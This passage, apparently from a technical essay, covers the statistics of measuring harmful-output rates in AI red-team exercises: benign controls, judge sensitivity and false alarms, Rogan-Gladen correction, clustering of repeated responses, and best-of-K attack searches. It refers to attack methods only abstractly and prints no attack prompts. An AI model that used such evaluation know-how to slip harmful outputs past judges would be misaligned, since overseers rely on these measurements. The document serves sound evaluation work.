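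Suppose the team adds 4,000 responses to benign rewrites and the judge flags 48 of them, compared with 24 of the 4,000 responses to the original benign prompts. If the two controls had the same false-alarm rate, each of the 72 flags would be equally likely to fall in either one, because the samples are the same size. The exact test gives a two-sided p-value below 0.01, so the rates almost certainly differ. With the rewrites as the control, the background in the on sample is 24 and the excess is 3, with a significance of only 0.5. The result depends on the choice of control, so the team shouldn't report the excess of 15 from the original prompts on its own. Averaging the two controls wouldn't help, because there is no reason to think the right false-alarm rate lies halfway between them.

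Agreement between two benign controls is limited evidence that their false-alarm rate is right. If the judge had flagged 24 responses in each control, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates would still run from about 0.54 to 1.84. Narrowing it to within about 20% either way would take some 230 flags in each control, or nearly 40,000 responses at the running example's rate. Two controls may also agree because they share a fault. Berge and colleagues compared four background methods on a patch of sky with no gamma-ray source. The methods agreed well except near two bright stars, where the telescopes recorded fewer events. Three of the four missed this dip. The exception was the template method, which took its background from the same spot. Similarly, two benign controls could agree perfectly and both be wrong because neither contains refusals.

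The controls should therefore differ from one another in the ways that red-team responses are unusual. Comparing ordinary prompts with benign rewrites tests the effect of topic, and comparing rewrites with and without the attack's wrapper tests the effect of the wrapper. Confirmed refusals test the remaining difference. The closest match to the astronomers' empty patch of sky is a mock red-team exercise, in which the same attackers use the same methods to pursue harmless goals. If the judge flags a higher share of responses in that exercise than in the benign control, the excess comes from the judge, and the real exercise would probably contain a similar one.

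## From excess flags to harmful outputs

The excess of 15 estimates how many harmful responses the judge caught. The model may have produced more, because judges also miss harmful responses. A benign control doesn't measure these misses, so estimating the harmful-output rate also requires the judge's sensitivity.

### The expected flag rate

Write $\eta$ for the sensitivity and $f$ for the false-alarm rate. The expected flag rate, which adds the flags on harmful responses to those on harmless ones, is then

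$$p=\eta\theta+f(1-\theta)=f+(\eta-f)\,\theta.$$

The on/off model takes the background to be $f$ times all 2,000 responses. This is slightly too high, because a harmful response cannot produce a false alarm. The exact expected number of false alarms is $2{,}000f(1-\theta)$. If 1% of responses are harmful, that is 11.9 instead of 12, a negligible difference.

Subtracting the expected number of false alarms undercounts harmful outputs when harm is common and the judge has a high false-alarm rate. The judge in *SARSteer* had a false-alarm rate of 13.7%. Applying that rate to all 500 responses gives 68.5 expected false alarms, well above the actual 43. Subtracting 68.5 from the judge's 226 flags leaves 157.5, fewer than the 183 harmful responses it correctly flagged.

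### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives an estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-\hat f}{\hat\eta-\hat f}=\frac{N_{\rm on}-\alpha N_{\rm off}}{n_{\rm on}\,(\hat\eta-\hat f)}.$$

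The second form follows because the on sample gives $\hat p=N_{\rm on}/n_{\rm on}$ and a harmless control gives $\hat f=N_{\rm off}/n_{\rm off}$. The numerator is the excess. For the *SARSteer* judge, whose sensitivity was 98.4%, dividing the excess of 157.5 by $0.984-0.137$ gives 186, the number of harmful responses that the readers found.

In the running example, suppose the sensitivity is 0.8. Then

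$$\hat\theta=\frac{0.0135-0.0060}{0.8-0.006}=0.94\%,$$

or about 19 harmful responses, of which the judge caught 15 and missed 4. Dividing the excess rate by 0.8 alone would also give 0.94%, since $f$ is so small. The correction has no bearing on whether there is any added harm, because dividing an excess by a positive constant cannot move it to or from zero.

The raw flag rate is too high when false alarms outnumber misses and too low when misses outnumber them. The two are equal when the true rate is $\theta=f/(f+1-\eta)$, which is 2.9% for this judge. The flag rate would therefore be too high for a model with a true rate of 1% and too low for one with a true rate of 10%.

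A sensitivity of 0.8 is realistic. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran two attacks on two Llama models. One author labelled all 1,040 responses to one of the attacks and found 48 harmful. The team then ran eight automated judges on the same responses. The table shows four of the judges.

| Judge | Harmful responses caught (of 48) | Harmless responses flagged (of 992) | $\eta-f$ | Magnification, $1/(\eta-f)$ |
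|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o with written criteria, yes/no answer | 39 | 8 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 0.23 | 4.4 |

The GPT-4o judge closely resembles the one in the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.81 and a false-alarm rate of 0.8%.

### Why a weak judge makes the estimate unstable

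The last column of the table shows how much the correction magnifies an error in the flag rate. The flag rate rises by $\eta-f$ for each unit of $\theta$, so the correction divides by that slope to recover $\theta$. A chance error of 0.3 percentage points in the flag rate becomes an error of about 0.4 points in $\theta$ when the slope is 0.8, and 3 points when it is 0.1. If sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate, the judge flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, so its flags carry no information about harm.

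Lee and colleagues give the variance, which grows as the inverse square of the slope. If $m$ known harmful responses were used to measure the sensitivity, it is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{(\eta-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n_{\rm on}}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{n_{\rm off}}+\theta^2\frac{\eta(1-\eta)}{m}\right].$$

The three terms come from the on sample, the control and the measurement of sensitivity. If the judge caught 40 of 50 known harmful responses, the standard error of $\hat\theta$ is 0.37 percentage points, and the terms contribute 79%, 17% and 3% of the variance, respectively. Uncertainty about sensitivity matters little here because sensitivity only rescales a small number. Fifty harmful examples are therefore enough, provided they resemble the harmful responses in the test.

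Lee and colleagues calculate the interval after adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each sample, which improves coverage when counts are low. Their method gives a 95% interval of 0.32% to 1.82% for the running example. They tested it on a simulated judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, using 1,000 test responses and 200 human labels. Intervals around the raw flag rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors canceled out. The corrected intervals had close to 95% coverage at every true rate from 0 to 1.

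### Calibrating the judge with human labels

Calibration here means comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels to measure $\eta$ and $f$. When harm is rare, most of the labelled responses should be harmless, because false alarms cause most of the error. At the running example's rates, the variance for a fixed number of labels is lowest with about 20 harmless responses for each harmful one. A benign control supplies harmless responses with almost no human effort, so that effort can go into finding harmful ones.

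At a rate of 0.94%, someone would have to read more than 5,000 random responses to find 50 harmful ones. A team could instead collect them from a model with weaker safeguards, but those may be more blatant than the harmful responses that get past stronger safeguards. If so, the measured sensitivity would be too high.

The false-alarm rate also has to be calculated as a share of harmless responses, and the sensitivity as a share of harmful ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked its judge against human labels on 270 responses and reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but these are 10 and 26 errors divided by all 270 responses. Together with the reported share of flags that were correct, 94.4%, these counts imply roughly 195 harmful responses and 75 harmless ones. The false-alarm rate is therefore about 13%, and the sensitivity about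 87%. Using the published 3.7% in the estimator would leave most of the false alarms in the estimate.

If people label a random part of the on sample itself, prediction-powered inference gives a more precise estimate than the Rogan-Gladen estimator. It starts from the human-labelled rate and adjusts it according to the difference between the judge's flag rates in the labelled part and in the rest. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this always has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. For a simulated judge that was right 60% of the time on both harmful and harmless responses, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of the best alternatives.

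Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan-Gladen, because prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the labelled data and the test data contain different proportions of harmful responses. Rogan-Gladen requires only that the judge's two error rates be the same in both. The disagreement is about where the labels come from. A benign control has a different harm rate from the on sample by design, so it works with Rogan-Gladen but not with prediction-powered inference.

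### When the judge errs differently on two systems

Even the weaker requirement of equal error rates is often not met when a team compares models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that each respond harmfully half the time. The judge is right on 80% of responses from each, yet the expected attack success rates are 0.60 and 0.46. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. The judge is therefore more likely to flag a response from the first system, whether or not the response is harmful.

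Correcting each system with its own error rates gives 0.5 for both. Using the first system's error rates for both gives 0.50 and 0.27, a larger false gap than the one between the raw rates.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies this shortcut of calibrating a judge on one model and reusing the result for another. If the calibration comes from model B, the bias in the estimate for model A is

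$$\frac{\theta_A(\eta_A-\eta_B)+(1-\theta_A)(f_A-f_B)}{\eta_B-f_B}.$$

Fiedler's test case concerned correct answers to exam questions rather than harm. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, placed Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with Qwen's calibration widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge's slope $\eta-f$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Calibrating each model separately avoided the confident error, but the interval for Gemma ran from 64 points behind Qwen to 53 points ahead.

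When harm is rare, $1-\theta_A$ is close to 1, so differences in false-alarm rates between models are the main source of error. If the false-alarm rate were 0.9% on a new model and 0.6% on the model used for calibration, the estimate for the new model would be about 0.37 percentage points too high. Lowering the sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.7 would shift the estimate by only 0.12 percentage points.

Fiedler advises reporting the slope for each model and the difference between them, and warns that a small difference does not prove sharing is safe. An example from Chouldechova and colleagues, in which the slope is 0.6 on both systems, shows why. Comparing sensitivity and false-alarm rate separately is better.

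The same problem appears in Wan and colleagues' data. For the attack with human-labeled responses, the labels gave success rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, too small a difference to tell which is higher. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, whereas OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The classifier missed 5 of Llama-2's 22 harmful responses but 16 of Llama-3's 26, nearly all of them answers to requests for misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 harmless Llama-3 responses, most of them refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. If a team used the classifier's Llama-2 sensitivity of 0.77 to correct both models' rates, it would underestimate Llama-3's rate by about half.

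### Harmful outputs in the control

So far the control has contained only harmless responses. If its harmful-output rate is $\theta_{\rm off}$, and the judge's error rates are the same in both samples, the expected counts are

$$\mathbb E[N_{\rm on}]=n_{\rm on}\,[f+(\eta-f)\theta],\qquad \mathbb E[N_{\rm off}]=n_{\rm off}\,[f+(\eta-f)\theta_{\rm off}],$$

and the expected excess, $n_{\rm on}(\eta-f)(\theta-\theta_{\rm off})$, covers only the added harm.

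Astronomers have had to solve a similar pair of equations. Archer, Benbow and colleagues (2018), in *Measurement of the Iron Spectrum in Cosmic Rays by VERITAS*, counted iron nuclei using four telescopes in Arizona. Cosmic rays arrive almost equally from every direction, so there was no iron-free patch of sky to use as a control. The team scored each event with a classifier and used high-scoring events as the on sample and low-scoring ones as the off sample. Both contained iron as well as lighter nuclei. Let $I$ be the total number of iron events and $L$ the number of lighter ones, and let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of each that fall in a given sample:

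$$N_{\rm on}=a_{\rm on}I+b_{\rm on}L,\qquad N_{\rm off}=a_{\rm off}I+b_{\rm off}L.$$

Simulations supplied the four shares, which left two equations with two unknowns:

$$I=\frac{b_{\rm off}N_{\rm on}-b_{\rm on}N_{\rm off}}{a_{\rm on}b_{\rm off}-a_{\rm off}b_{\rm on}}.$$

In red teaming, let $H$ be the number of correct flags in the on sample and $F$ the number of false alarms in the control. Let $\rho$ be the rate of correct flags in the control divided by that in the on sample. Then

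$$N_{\rm on}=H+\alpha F,\qquad N_{\rm off}=\frac{\rho}{\alpha}H+F,\qquad\text{so}\qquad H=\frac{N_{\rm on}-\alpha N_{\rm off}}{1-\rho}.$$

The plain excess underestimates the total by a fraction $\rho$. If the control were as harmful as the on sample, $\rho$ would be 1 and we could not estimate the total from the counts.

In the earlier case with 4 harmful responses among the 24 control flags, $\rho=0.1/0.85=0.118$ and $H=15/0.882=17$, as before. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the harmful-output rate is 1.07%, made up of 0.13% that benign prompts also produce and 0.94% that the attacks add.

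A red team has no simulation to supply $\rho$, but it can read the control flags, which also gives a more precise estimate of $H$. If $\rho$ were known exactly from another source, the standard error of $H$ would be $\sqrt{33}/0.882$, or 6.5. Counting the 20 false alarms directly reduces it to $\sqrt{27+0.25\times20}$, or 5.7.

### Reading the flags instead

If people can read 24 control flags, they can also read the 27 flags in the on sample, which makes much of this method unnecessary for a test this small. Suppose readers confirm that 15 of the 27 are harmful. The exact 95% Poisson interval for 15 events is 8.4 to 24.7, or 0.42% to 1.24% of the responses, which is narrower than the 0.23% to 1.37% from the profile likelihood. Reading the flags also removes the background ratio $k$ from the calculation and identifies the harmful responses, which the developer needs in order to fix anything.

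Reading the flagged responses shows what share of the flags is correct, here 56%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies attack success rates by this share. It left unflagged responses unread because nearly all of them were refusals or other harmless text, and labelling them would have used up the budget.

Responses without a flag can also be harmful. In the running example, 1,973 responses have no flag. If people read 300 of them at random and find nothing harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 1%. That still allows about 20 missed responses, more than the 15 confirmed. Using a judge that flags more readily can reduce the number missed, and if people check every flag, a false alarm only adds reading time. In Wan and colleagues' data, Llama Guard 3 flagged 65 responses, 45 of them correctly, so anyone who read those 65 would have found all but 3 of the 48 harmful responses.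 The HarmBench classifier flagged only 33 responses but missed 21 harmful ones.

Human effort may be better spent labeling test responses directly than calibrating a judge. Lee and colleagues work out the condition under which a corrected judge gives a more precise answer than the same number of human labels applied to test responses. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between pairs of model answers, met this condition. The running example's judge would narrowly fail it too, so a judge like this is worth correcting mainly because the control's harmless labels take so little effort to obtain.

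Subtraction becomes more attractive when there are too many flags to read. If the running example were a thousand times larger, with 27,000 flags in the on sample and 24,000 in the control, the excess would be 15,000 with a standard error of about 180. Reading 200 random flags and confirming 56% of them would also give an estimate of 15,000, but with a standard error of about 950. The subtraction looks five times as precise, but an error of 8% in $k$ would shift its estimate by 960. A team that doesn't know $k$ to within 8% would do better to read the 200 flags.

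Readers can also be unreliable. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) had two people label 240 responses, deliberately including many on which automated judges disagreed. After the two resolved their disagreements, 132 responses were clearly safe or clearly harmful, and the rest were ambiguous or partial. Wan and colleagues note that a reader who can program can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. In such cases the reader has a false-alarm rate, as an automated judge does, and a control can measure it. The team mixes the control flags with the red-team flags, hides their source from the readers, and subtracts the scaled number of control flags that the readers confirm.

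Subtraction is necessary when the harm can't be identified from any single output. Suppose that an attack makes a shopping assistant recommend one company's product more often. Any given recommendation could be honest advice, so reading them one by one would not show which ones the attack caused. If the judge flags every response that recommends the product, the excess over the control estimates how many recommendations the attack added.

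## Repeated responses and related prompts

The 2,000 red-team responses are made up of ten responses to each of 200 prompts, and a prompt that elicits a harmful response once will probably do so again. The standard error of 5.7 flags assumes that the responses are independent. Whether this assumption makes the standard error too small depends on which prompts the result is meant to cover.

### A fixed set of prompts

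Suppose first that the team only wants to know how the model responds to these 200 prompts. Let $J$ be the number of prompts, $m$ the number of responses to each, and $n=Jm$ the total. Prompt $i$ has its own flag probability $p_i$. Across the prompts, these probabilities have mean $p$ and variance $v$. If the responses to a given prompt are independent of one another, their variances simply add:

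$$\operatorname{Var}(N)=m\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)=n\,[\,p(1-p)-v\,].$$

The Poisson variance, $np$, is larger, so unequal flag rates make the count vary less. In the extreme case, two prompts always produce flagged responses and the other 198 never do. The team would then count exactly 20 flags every time it repeated the exercise.

### Prompts that stand for others

More often, the 200 prompts stand for a wider population, such as all the prompts that a red team with the same brief might have written. A repeat of the exercise would then use 200 new prompts, with new values of $p_i$. This adds a second source of variation, the variance of $m\sum p_i$, which is $m^2Jv$ or $nmv$. Adding it to the first gives

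$$\operatorname{Var}(N)=n\,[\,p(1-p)+(m-1)v\,]=n\,p(1-p)\,[\,1+(m-1)r\,],\qquad r=\frac{v}{p(1-p)}.$$

Here $r$ is the intra-cluster correlation, the correlation between the outcomes of two responses to the same prompt. The factor $1+(m-1)r$ is called the design effect. With one response per prompt ($m=1$), it equals 1 however unequal the prompts are. Overdispersion, meaning variance beyond the Poisson value, therefore requires both unequal prompts and repeated responses.

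With ten responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. If it applies to both samples, the running example's significance falls from 2.87 to $2.87/\sqrt{1.9}=2.08$, and the one-sided p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.019. The standard error of the excess grows from 5.7 to 7.9, which gives a 95% interval of $-0.5$ to 30.5 flags.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, treats the two targets as separate quantities, benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Confusing them can produce a misleading confidence interval. For *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), Zhou, Wen and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. An ordinary binomial interval on the pooled runs was about twice as wide as it should be for accuracy on those 99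 problems, and about half as wide as it should be for accuracy on new ones.

A team that cares only about its own 200 prompts still needs the second variance for the control, because the benign prompts are used only to predict false alarms on other text. With a correlation of 0.1 in both samples, the variance of the excess is $0.9\times27+0.25\times1.9\times24=35.7$, so the standard error is 6.0.

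Different prompts can also resemble one another. If the 200 prompts are ten phrasings each of 20 goals, the cluster is the goal, with 100 responses. Even a correlation of 0.02 between responses that share a goal then gives a design effect of about 3. (When an attacker adapts each prompt to the model's last answer, the whole campaign is one cluster.)

### Measured correlations

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, five times each. It reports a correlation of about 0.022 for prompt identity, the lowest published value for refusals. With ten responses per prompt, that correlation would make the design effect only 1.2 and leave the running example's significance at 2.6.

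This number is unsuitable for a red team to reuse because it comes from a regression that pools all 19 models, whose refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Two responses to the same prompt in that pool usually come from different models and so often differ, which makes the number a poor measure of how similar one model's answers are. Weidener and colleagues also estimated how much more often Anthropic's models refuse. Their interval for the odds ratio was 14.6 to 30.3 when they clustered by prompt and 5.7 to 77.6 when they clustered by model.

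Within a single model, responses to the same prompt are much more alike. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, at various temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, all 20 responses got the same label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) for 72% to 82% of prompts.

Larsen does not report a correlation, but the published averages imply a lower bound. For Llama 3.1 8B, 94.4% of responses on average matched their prompt's most common label, so the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ for refusing or not refusing cannot be much above 0.059. The model refused 79.3% of the time, so the total variance is $0.793\times0.207=0.164$, and the correlation is at least about $1-0.059/0.164=0.64$. The same calculation gives lower bounds of 0.78 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.57 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For Qwen3 8B, which refused 92.5% of the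 time, the lower bound is too low to be useful.

Attack success shows a similar pattern. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits distributions of success rates across harmful requests, and the typical fits imply correlations above 0.25.

Correlations between repeated responses are mostly high in other tasks too. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of whether models name individual people in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) repeated survey questions ten times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025)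 had models rate the same item ten times, and the ten ratings carried as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. This result matters to a team that runs its judge repeatedly on each response.

| Repeated outcome | Correlation | Design effect with ten repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, 19 models pooled (Weidener and colleagues) | 0.022 | 1.2 |
| Naming a person (*Who Gets Named*) | 0.26 | 3.3 |
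| Refusals, three single models (from Larsen's averages) | at least 0.57 to 0.78 | at least 6.1 to 8.0 |
| Passing a programming test (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.59 to 0.95 | 6.3 to 9.6 |
| Survey answers (*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*) | 0.60 to 0.98 | 6.4 to 9.8 |
| Ratings of one item (*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*) | 0.50 to 0.93 | 5.5 to 9.4 |

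When Larsen raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the share of prompts on which Llama's label changed between random seeds rose from 5.1% to 23.6%. At temperature 0, Llama gave five identical responses to 73.4% of prompts. Ten responses at that setting are often identical, and when they are, any disagreement between their labels comes from the judge.

None of these values is safe to assume for a test in which only 1% of responses get a flag. In the running example, the 27 flags would fall on six or seven prompts if the correlation were 0.6, and on about 18 if it were 0.1. The analyst can check which is closer to the data.

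### A check on the counts per prompt

Suppose that the flags in the running example fall like this:

| Flags among a prompt's ten responses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts (200) | 182 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Control prompts (400) | 378 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Write $y_i$ for the count from prompt $i$ and $\bar y$ for the average count. The check divides the observed variance of the counts by the variance that equal, independent responses would give:

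$$D=\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2/(J-1)}{m\,\hat p(1-\hat p)},\qquad \hat r=\frac{D-1}{m-1}.$$

$D$ estimates the design effect directly. It is $0.258/0.133=1.94$ for the red-team prompts, which gives $\hat r=0.10$, and 1.12 for the control, which gives $\hat r=0.01$. The two samples need separate estimates. *Who Gets Named* warns that pooling them would count the difference between the samples as variation between prompts, and so penalise the largest effects most.

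One can test whether a value of $D$ could be due to chance by counting the pairs of flags that share a prompt. A prompt with four flags has six such pairs, one with three flags has three, and one with two flags has one. The red-team sample has 14 pairs in total, but we would expect about 1.6 if the 27 flags had landed at random among the 2,000 responses. Shuffling the flags at random 10,000 times and recounting the pairs each time gives a p-value. Hardly any shuffle would reach 14. The control has two pairs where we would expect 0.6, which happens by chance about one time in eight.

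A high $D$ shows only that the prompts differ in how often they draw flags, so the interval needs to be wider only if the prompts represent a larger set. The estimate of $D$ is also rough, since removing the one prompt that drew four flags would lower it from 1.94 to 1.61. If prompts share goals, the analyst should repeat the check with counts per goal.

The check requires the counts per prompt, which developers seldom publish. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an early example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, published in 2023. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and reported four on which it gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four of 328 is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card does not include the number that were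 harmful.

The rate per response therefore cannot be determined. If one bad response was enough for a prompt to count, the total number of bad responses could be anything from 4 to 20, a rate of 0.24% to 1.22%. The card also says that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses. Kaur reads this as a verbal description of intra-cluster correlation. Kaur looked at nine public documents from leading developers and found none that reported how its repeated responses depended on one another.

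### One response per prompt

The simplest remedy is to avoid repeats. With 2,000 prompts and one response to each, the ordinary formulas apply, as long as the prompts are not variations on a few goals. Templates and paraphrases are the easiest way to get 2,000 prompts, but they reintroduce the clustering.

A team that can write only 200 prompts still gains from repeats, but the gain is limited. At a correlation of 0.1, its 2,000 responses give as much information as about 1,050 independent ones, and more repeats could never raise that number above $200/0.1=2{,}000$. At a correlation of 0.7, the limit is 286. Zhou and colleagues conclude that on their programming problems, a second or third run was mainly useful for measuring the correlation, which is impossible with one run. A thousand prompts with two responses each would also allow that measurement, and would keep the design effect at 1.1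 if the correlation is 0.1.

If the responses already exist, the analyst can count flagged prompts instead of flagged responses. The table above has 18 flagged prompts out of 200 and 22 out of 400, and the exact binomial test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.083. This test compares rates per prompt, and it discards information about how many responses to each prompt were flagged. It is most useful when flags are very rare. In the second example, 4 flags against 1 gave a p-value of 0.045. If all 4 came from a single prompt, the comparison would be one flagged prompt against one, and the p-value would be 0.56.

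### Resampling prompts

The bootstrap imitates a repeat of the experiment by resampling the data. To respect the clusters, the analyst resamples whole prompts:

1. Draw 200 red-team prompts at random from the 200, with replacement, and keep all ten responses to each.
2. Draw 400 control prompts in the same way.
3. Compute the excess, and repeat the whole procedure some 10,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the interval.

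*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle stored memories, does this because responses to one prompt tend to share failures. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests defences against automated social engineering, resamples 20 families of related scenarios and keeps every variant of each family together. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) simulated 500 survey respondents using only 57 to 120 distinct prompts. Resampling prompts instead of respondents made the median interval 2.27 times as wide.

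For the standard error alone, no simulation is necessary. Writing $z_j$ for the control counts, the bootstrap excesses have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2+\alpha^2\sum_j(z_j-\bar z)^2}=\sqrt{51.4+0.25\times26.6}=7.6.$$

This is the clustered standard error that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for evaluations, adapted to counts. The 95% interval is about 0.1 to 29.9 flags, wider than the 3.7 to 26.3 from the Poisson formula.

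Both methods need many clusters and many flags. With one flagged control prompt, 37% of the resampled controls contain no flags. If the original control has no flags, every resample gives a background estimate of zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested methods for computing intervals on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions. When questions were clustered and samples were small, intervals based on the clustered standard error missed the true value too often, as did those from the formula that ignores clustering. Bootstrap intervals also performed poorly. Of the methods tested, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

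### Modelling the spread between prompts

The model that Bowyer and colleagues used is the beta-binomial. It assumes that each prompt's flag probability comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With parameters $a$ and $b$, the probability of $y$ flags in $m$ responses is

$$P(y)=\binom{m}{y}\frac{\mathrm B(a+y,\;b+m-y)}{\mathrm B(a,b)},\qquad p=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad r=\frac{1}{a+b+1},$$

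where $\mathrm B$ is the beta function. The analyst fits the red-team and control prompts separately, by maximum likelihood or with priors, and subtracts the two values of $p$.

The Bayesian version did well in the simulations partly because the simulated data came from the same model and priors that the method assumed. The priors also need changing before a red team uses them. Bowyer and colleagues give $a+b$ an exponential distribution with mean 1, which puts the median correlation at about 0.6 and the chance of a correlation below 0.1 at roughly 1 in 8,000. The red-team counts in the table above suggest a correlation of about 0.1, so this prior would conflict with the data and make the interval too wide. A uniform prior on $r$ between 0 and 1 is a more reasonable start.

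Kaur advises fitting the beta-binomial rather than using the common shortcut of dividing the sample size by the design effect and putting the result into an ordinary binomial formula. When a test produces no flags, the shortcut overstates how much clustering weakens the evidence. If 2,000 independent responses produce no flags, the 95% upper limit on the flag rate is 0.15%. With ten responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the shortcut treats the sample as 1,053 independent responses and gives a limit of 0.28%, while the beta-binomial gives 0.21%.

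When a cluster has no fixed maximum number of flags, as with long conversations of varying length, the negative binomial distribution replaces the beta-binomial. It is a Poisson distribution whose mean varies across clusters according to a gamma distribution. When flags are rare, the two models give nearly the same answer.

### Analysis by pairs

If the control consists of benign rewrites of the red-team prompts, the analyst can compare each prompt with its own rewrites. Suppose that the 400 control prompts are two rewrites of each of the 200 red-team prompts. For each red-team prompt, let $z_i$ now be the number of flags among the 20 responses to its rewrites, and let $d_i=y_i-0.5z_i$. The differences add up to the same excess of 15, with a standard error of $\sqrt{\sum(d_i-\bar d)^2}$.

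Pairing helps when a topic that confuses the judge does so in both versions, because the shared part of the error cancels. If $y_i$ and $z_i$ had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would fall from 7.6 to about 6.8. If they were uncorrelated, pairing would not reduce it.

When each prompt has one twin and a regression gives each pair its own intercept, regression software makes it easy to cluster the standard errors by individual prompt by mistake. *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors* (2019) proves that clustering by pair gives exactly twice the variance of clustering by prompt. If the pair-clustered variance is the right one, clustering by prompt makes the standard error 29% too small, and a test at a nominal 5% level falsely rejects about 17% of the time.

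Pairs that share a topic may themselves form clusters, so *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) computes the correlation and design effect on the paired differences. It compares models on 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects. With about 860 questions per subject, a correlation of only 0.002 would give a design effect of 2.7.

Comparing two models on the same red-team prompts is also a paired analysis. *Who Gets Named* put each prompt to four models and tested the differences between models by shuffling the outcomes within each prompt. Widening the intervals for those differences by the design effect would adjust them in the wrong direction, because a hard prompt is hard for every model and its difficulty cancels out in the comparison.

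## When the search for harmful outputs depends on the model's answers

A red team usually reads each answer before it writes the next prompt, whereas astronomers fix a telescope's exposure before an observation starts. The team gives up on approaches that fail, stops when one succeeds and keeps the prompts that worked. Searching this way changes what the counts estimate, and collecting more responses does not fix that. The design effect, by contrast, only widens the interval.

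### The best of several tries

Many automated attacks make up to $K$ tries at each goal and count the goal as a success if any try works. If every try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

False alarms also accumulate over the tries in a search, as they did in the per-prompt rates earlier. At a false-alarm rate of 0.6% per try, 45% of 100-try searches will contain at least one flag even if the model never produces anything harmful.

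A team that makes 100 tries at each of 200 goals against such a model should expect about 90 flagged goals. If its control has only one response to each of 200 benign prompts, the control will contain about one flag, and subtracting it will leave about 89 apparent successes. A control with 100 tries per prompt would also have about 90 flagged prompts, so the excess would be close to zero.

At rates this high, plain subtraction also undercounts real successes, as it did for the *SARSteer* judge. Let $P_{\rm on}$ and $P_{\rm off}$ be the shares of goals flagged in the two samples, and let $h$ be the share of goals on which the search produced harm that the judge caught. If false alarms are independent of real successes, the Rogan-Gladen estimator becomes

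$$h=\frac{P_{\rm on}-P_{\rm off}}{1-P_{\rm off}}.$$

With 120 of 200 goals flagged in the on sample and 90 of 200 in the control, subtraction gives 15%, while this formula gives 27%.

The 45% assumes that every prompt has the same false-alarm rate. If the rates differ, extra tries are partly wasted on prompts that were going to be flagged anyway. For success probabilities that follow a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, Feng and colleagues give the best-of-$K$ rate as

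$$1-\frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+K)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+K)}.$$

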